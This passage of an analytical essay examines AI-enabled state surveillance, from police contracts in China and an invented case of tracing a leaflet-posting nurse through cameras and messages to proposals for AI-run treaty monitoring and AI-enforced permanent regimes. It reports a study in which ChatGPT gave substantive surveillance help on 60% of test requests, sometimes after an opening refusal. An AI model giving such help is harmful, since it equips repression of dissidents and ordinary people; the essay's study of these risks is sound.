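Chinese suppliers have strong reasons to accept police contracts. Beraja and colleagues followed face recognition companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting.

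### What a model will help with

A supplier's rules also depend on the model refusing requests that its developer would not want it to fulfil. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded requests for help with tasks such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing surveillance software and censoring content. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60%. Some answers opened with a refusal or an ethical warning but then supplied the instructions.

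Hussain developed the requests partly by trying them out on ChatGPT, and they do not represent what real users ask, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some of the tasks also have innocent uses. The code for recognising faces on several cameras might be the same whether the system guards a warehouse or tracks dissidents. A model that refused every such request would be useless to many honest engineers, while one that judged requests by their stated purpose would depend on users telling the truth.

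Open-weight models weaken both kinds of limit. A state can download one, ignore the developer's terms and retrain the model for police work. Companies that keep their weights private can still withhold their best models and agents, which may matter for complicated investigations. But states can already download the cheap model that could read a whole country's transcripts for about $430 million a year.

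## Whether general AI is needed and what near-perfect recognition would change

The cheap model that could read a whole country's transcripts falls short of general AI, which could do most of the intellectual work a person can, including investigating a case from start to finish. Years before language models could follow a telephone call, writers on the dangers of advanced AI were discussing what kind of AI would be needed for mass monitoring. Most of them wanted the monitoring in order to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and were not thinking about dictators.

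### Early proposals for AI-run surveillance

In 1966, when the American military was linking its command systems by computer, Douglas Parkhill imagined a "computer utility" that could help the United Nations keep the peace. Carl Shulman gave a more definite version of this idea, using AI, in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), a paper on how far the history of nuclear weapons applies to software as capable as skilled humans. He suggested that narrow AI and early general AI could analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping to check that nobody was secretly building something more advanced. He was writing about future software, and in the same year the best speech recogniser that British agencies tried on intercepted calls got 60% of the words wrong.

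Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why a treaty on AI would need intrusive monitoring. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every participating country. They would also have to catch violations quickly. Other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly designs better AI, might make the violator too strong to punish. Shulman and Armstrong thought early AI systems might make the monitoring workable. They probably overstated how easy AI research is to hide, since training a leading model now takes an enormous data centre, though a small team with a new idea is still hard to detect.

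Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, assumed a much stronger technology, software that copies the working of a human brain. A state could test one such emulation exhaustively for loyalty, save it, and run billions of copies as soldiers, officials and police. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its opinions could drift. There might be as many watchers as other residents, and a government could use them to ban weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution or establish permanent totalitarian rule. Today's language models are not brain emulations, but an operator can copy them just as freely and start every case from the same saved state.

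*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a single general AI, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a vast number of robots. The AI would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought a determined effort could produce it in "a couple decades". When people objected that the surveillance was too hard, he answered that the technology was "advancing bloody fast". He was right, but his plan also needs a superhuman machine that keeps its goals for up to two centuries, and he conceded that nobody could specify those goals precisely. A 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back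 more advanced AI forever.

*Narrow AI Nanny* objects that a superintelligent nanny would be hard to control, and proposes a "global surveillance state" run by narrow AI instead. It cites China, which already used a more limited system against ordinary crime. The obvious drawback is that the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, and would then watch anyone who might build general AI without permission. The software is also supposed to predict what terrorists will do, which is much harder than recognising them and can go wrong, as when SKYNET gave a journalist a high score.

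Shulman's treaties need governments to cooperate, and so does Goertzel's nanny, unless one party installs it without asking the others. The political difficulties are at least as serious as the technical ones. Voters are unlikely to accept worldwide surveillance to guard against a speculative danger from AI, and a single country that refused to join could defeat the purpose. Inspectors would also have to define what they were looking for, though no sharp line separates narrow AI from general AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that an inspector who can verify a treaty may also learn where a country is vulnerable, so better monitoring can make a government less willing to sign. In 2010, Shulman proposed that joint teams of copies from rival states do the inspecting and be allowed to send only short, public messages. That might protect military secrets, but an August 2026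 War on the Rocks article on verifying AI agreements points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

### Two views of what the work requires

A dictator does not need a treaty to watch his own population, so for domestic surveillance only the technical question remains. One view is that a chain of narrow systems is enough, because recognising a face, following a car and matching an identity number are separate tasks. Xinjiang supports this view, since police there sent thousands of people to camps using a platform that relied on little more than database rules. According to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), Bostrom also thought that a state making full use of 2019 technology could stop a good part of the threats that worried him.

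The opposing view is that nobody can list in advance every act that might be a sign of disloyalty, so a chain of narrow systems finds only what its designers expected, and human analysts have to interpret the rest. On this view, the state remains short of analysts until software can understand context as they do.

An invented case helps to compare the two. At night, someone has been putting up leaflets opposing a new dam. On Wednesday morning a cleaner finds one in a tram shelter and takes it to the police. An officer searches the camera footage for "a person sticking paper to a wall at night", and a vision-language model finds footage from 1.40 a.m. of a woman with a scarf over her face. Tracking software follows her rucksack across four cameras to a tram. She lowers the scarf at a ticket gate, where face recognition identifies her as Mira, a school nurse.

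A language model then reads two years of Mira's messages. Before each of the last three leaflet nights, she told her brother that "the plasters have come". School nurses do order plasters, but the school's accounts show no deliveries in those weeks, and the brother works for a printer. But Mira had also promised to put up notices about her sister's missing cat that same night, and the camera was too far away to show what was on the paper. An AI agent requests later footage of the shelter, which shows a white sheet where she had been standing, while the cat notices are yellow.

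The leaflet asks for higher compensation for flooded farms, and the law forbids "obstructing national projects". Somebody has to decide whether the request counts as obstruction. The governor has not yet decided whether to arrest the dam's opponents or pay them.

| Step | Hours of work for people | What can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Find the moment in the footage | 6 | General-purpose model |
| Follow the woman between cameras | 8 | Narrow system |
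| Identify her | 3 | Narrow system |
| Read two years of messages | 40 | General-purpose model |
| Check innocent explanations | 6 | General-purpose model, as an agent |
| Decide whether the leaflet is a crime | 1 | Person |
| Draft the arrest order | 2 | General-purpose model |
| Sign it and arrest her | 4 | People |

The hours are guesses to make the comparison easier. If software cuts the human work on a case from H hours to h, the same staff can handle H ÷ h times as many cases. Narrow systems leave 59 of the 70 hours, so capacity rises by less than a fifth. Adding general-purpose models leaves 5 hours, which raises capacity to 14 times the original. General AI that could also settle the legal question would leave only the 4 hours of signing and arrest, raising capacity to 17.5 times the original.

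The step from narrow systems to today's general-purpose models therefore matters far more here than the step from those models to general AI, though the need to check the model's work could change that. If an officer has to spend five hours checking the model's account of the messages, 10 hours of work remain and the gain falls from 14-fold to 7-fold. A more capable system would be useful mainly because officers could trust it without checking.

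Whether the police need even general-purpose models depends on how many cases they open. If each officer works 1,800 hours a year, a million cases like Mira's would occupy about 33,000 officers for a year with only narrow systems. That is well below Pei's lowest estimate of the number of specialist political police in China. Narrow systems, with people doing the steps between them, can therefore support a very repressive state, but not one that examines everybody this closely. Without language models, investigating 1% of 1.4 billion people each month would take more than 5 million officers.

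### If recognition and search almost never failed

Suppose next that the software identifies every face and voice it records, transcribes every word correctly and finds every passage that fits a question. If it made one false alarm per billion people, the earlier search for 1,000 plotters among 100 million adults would list all 1,000, with a one in ten chance of also listing an innocent person. The rarity of plotters would no longer protect anyone, as long as officials could describe plotting in terms of things people had recorded themselves saying or doing.

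If recognition software were nearly perfect and cheap, the police would have no technical reason to begin with suspects. The Stasi had to concentrate on chosen targets, but with such software, leaving someone out would save almost nothing. The police would therefore examine everyone by default and would need a reason to exempt someone.

The past would become searchable too. If one day in 1,000 contains a remark that could get its speaker into trouble, the chance of at least one such remark in ten years of records is

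1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

An officer could pick almost anyone and find a pretext, much as Israeli officers described doing with the archive of Palestinian calls. A new government could also search for statements that were harmless when people made them. Someone who praised a minister in 2026 might have to explain it in 2036, after the minister's fall, even if they had been careful about what they said since.

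Near-perfect recognition would make minor rules enforceable. Schneier and Penney (2026) imagine systems that notice littering or jaywalking, link it to the person's official record and issue a fine on the spot (*AI Surveillance and Social Progress*). If a person breaks some small rule twice a week and one offence in 1,000 currently leads to a fine, they are fined about once every ten years. With perfect detection, they would be fined 104 times a year. Few governments would want that, so they would either relax the rules or choose whom to fine. Choosing whom to fine suits a dictator better, because the police can punish a critic for jaywalking and truthfully say that the critic broke the law.

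Schneier and Penney are more worried about what people would stop trying. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and widely thought immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, which they say was possible only because a counterculture lived differently and let others see that it did no harm. They argue that social progress becomes "impossible" if surveillance prevents such experiments. That is probably too strong, since people can also change a law by arguing about it or by seeing what happens in a country that has already changed it. But both are difficult in a state that punishes argument and blocks foreign news. Schneier and Penney also acknowledge that there is no real historical precedent, so their prediction rests on the psychology of self-censorship.

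Political organising would be easier to stop early. Suppose a group starts with five members and doubles each month, and the police have an independent 2% chance each month of noticing each member's activity. The group then has a 49% chance of reaching 40 members before the police notice anyone (0.98³⁵, because it passes through 5, 10 and 20 members on the way). If the monthly chance were 50% instead, the police would find 97% of such groups in the first month, when there are only five people to arrest. The ruler would also need fewer loyal staff, since AI agents can replace many of the insiders who read and investigate.

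Even perfect recognition would not break encryption, recover unrecorded conversations, show whether a threat was serious, settle what counts as disloyalty or make arrests. Records can also be false even when the software reads them correctly. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, calls AI a boon to counterintelligence surveillance but warns officers about fabricators who use it. A neighbour with a grudge could fake a recording just as easily.

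### Whether totalitarian rule could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that technology might remove the weaknesses that ended earlier totalitarian regimes. While preparing the chapter, he wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing one can say about those regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

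Caplan blamed the instability of past totalitarian regimes on succession and the outside world. New leaders tended to believe less in the system than the founders had, and richer, freer countries gave both leaders and subjects something to compare it with. Medicine that greatly extended a leader's life would postpone the succession, and brain scans or genetic tests might help to select loyal successors. A world government would remove the comparison. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These numbers are only his judgement, but they show that he feared political unification much more than any particular technology.

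This argument depends only partly on surveillance of the public. Stalin's and Mao's successors loosened the system from above, and cameras in every street would not have stopped them. Better monitoring makes a revolt less likely, but a ruler who wants the regime to last also has to control the next ruler. Caplan was not very alarmed. After reading the whole book that included his chapter, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing a career, still cites his argument.

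Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offered a different solution to the succession problem in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). A regime could store a detailed digital record of its goals, including AI systems that could work out how those goals apply to new situations. Other AI systems would govern and enforce the regime's rules. The regime could compare each one with the stored original and replace any whose goals had drifted, so no leader would ever have to die or retire. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume both general AI and a reliable way of giving it chosen goals.

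Copying makes these enormous numbers possible. Suppose ten computers in different places hold the goals, each has a 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the regime replaces any losses every New Year. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. But copying protects only against separate accidents. If all ten share a flaw that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of making them misapply the goals, the regime lasts a thousand years on average, however many copies it keeps. Checking the copies against the original would not help if the flaw is in the original or in the checking software.

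Rival states are another obstacle. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. According to the article, a race without restraint could give the United States or China an irreversible lead and possibly produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Threats of sabotage would be a deliberate check on totalitarianism, whereas in Caplan's account the outside world acted as a check by example. They work only if rivals can detect a project in time, which raises again the monitoring problem that Shulman began with.

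### Bostrom's case for surveillance and its critics

Bostrom argues for the freedom tag as part of his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, ordinary policing would be too slow.

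*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on how easy it is to make a weapon that could cause one. Suppose one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, which is 80 people in a population of 8 billion, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 55% a year (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). The danger is far smaller if making the weapon takes a team of five such people, who first have to find one another.

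The same example shows that surveillance would have to be much better to prevent the catastrophes Bostrom describes than to keep a dictator in power. A system that stopped 90% of the 80 people would still leave eight people and a 55% chance of catastrophe within ten years, whereas a dictator who catches 90% of the opposition's organisers has probably defeated it. A state could therefore justify a system as a way to prevent catastrophe but build one that is good enough only for repression. Expanded policing might also radicalise some of the people being watched and so increase the number who want to do harm.

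In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that surveillance isn't necessary against engineered diseases, because very good vaccines or protective equipment would also work. Another replies that the essay treats Bostrom as advocating positions he only analyses. The reply is fair because Bostrom presents ubiquitous surveillance as a response to consider if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he leaves open whether it is.

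Michael Nielsen, a physicist, takes catastrophic threats seriously but is very reluctant to accept surveillance as the remedy. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect such threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He is encouraged that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, since that leaves obvious improvements to try. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average citizen, yet seems to have done little harm with it. This comparison supports his idea less than he suggests, because Apple can't imprison him and its customers can leave.

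### Inspection that reveals less, and watching the watchers

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, sees a more concrete reason for hope in the fact that automated inspection can reveal less than human inspection. A guard who searches a bag for explosives also sees the owner's medicines and letters, while a sniffer dog reveals only whether there are explosives. Software can do the same. To find phones that were near all three robberies in a series, police usually collect the records of every phone that was near any of them, perhaps 150,000. With a suitable form of encryption, computers can compare the three lists and disclose only the one or two phones that appear on all of them.

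The philosopher Mark Walker similarly proposed cameras that would edit out people but leave in bombs, because he expected the public to sabotage any system that invaded its privacy too much. Hiding people's faces would not be enough, since research on deanonymisation shows that movements and habits can identify them. Garfinkel's method avoids this problem by releasing only the answer to a question. But somebody has to choose the question, and if the secret police ask "who has criticised the president?", the software can name the critics while keeping everyone's medicines and love letters secret.

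David Brin, a science fiction writer, argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread no matter what anyone did, so citizens should insist on being able to watch the authorities in return. The engineer Steve Mann calls this "sousveillance", or watching from below, and built wearable cameras for it. Near-perfect recognition would also help citizens do this, since a bystander's phone could identify a masked policeman as easily as a street camera could identify the bystander.

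Schneier objected in 2008 that equal visibility does not bring equal power. A police officer who demands someone's identity card can look the person up and arrest them, but a citizen who learns the officer's name can do neither. A recording of the officer's conduct helps only if a court, a newspaper or voters can punish him for it.
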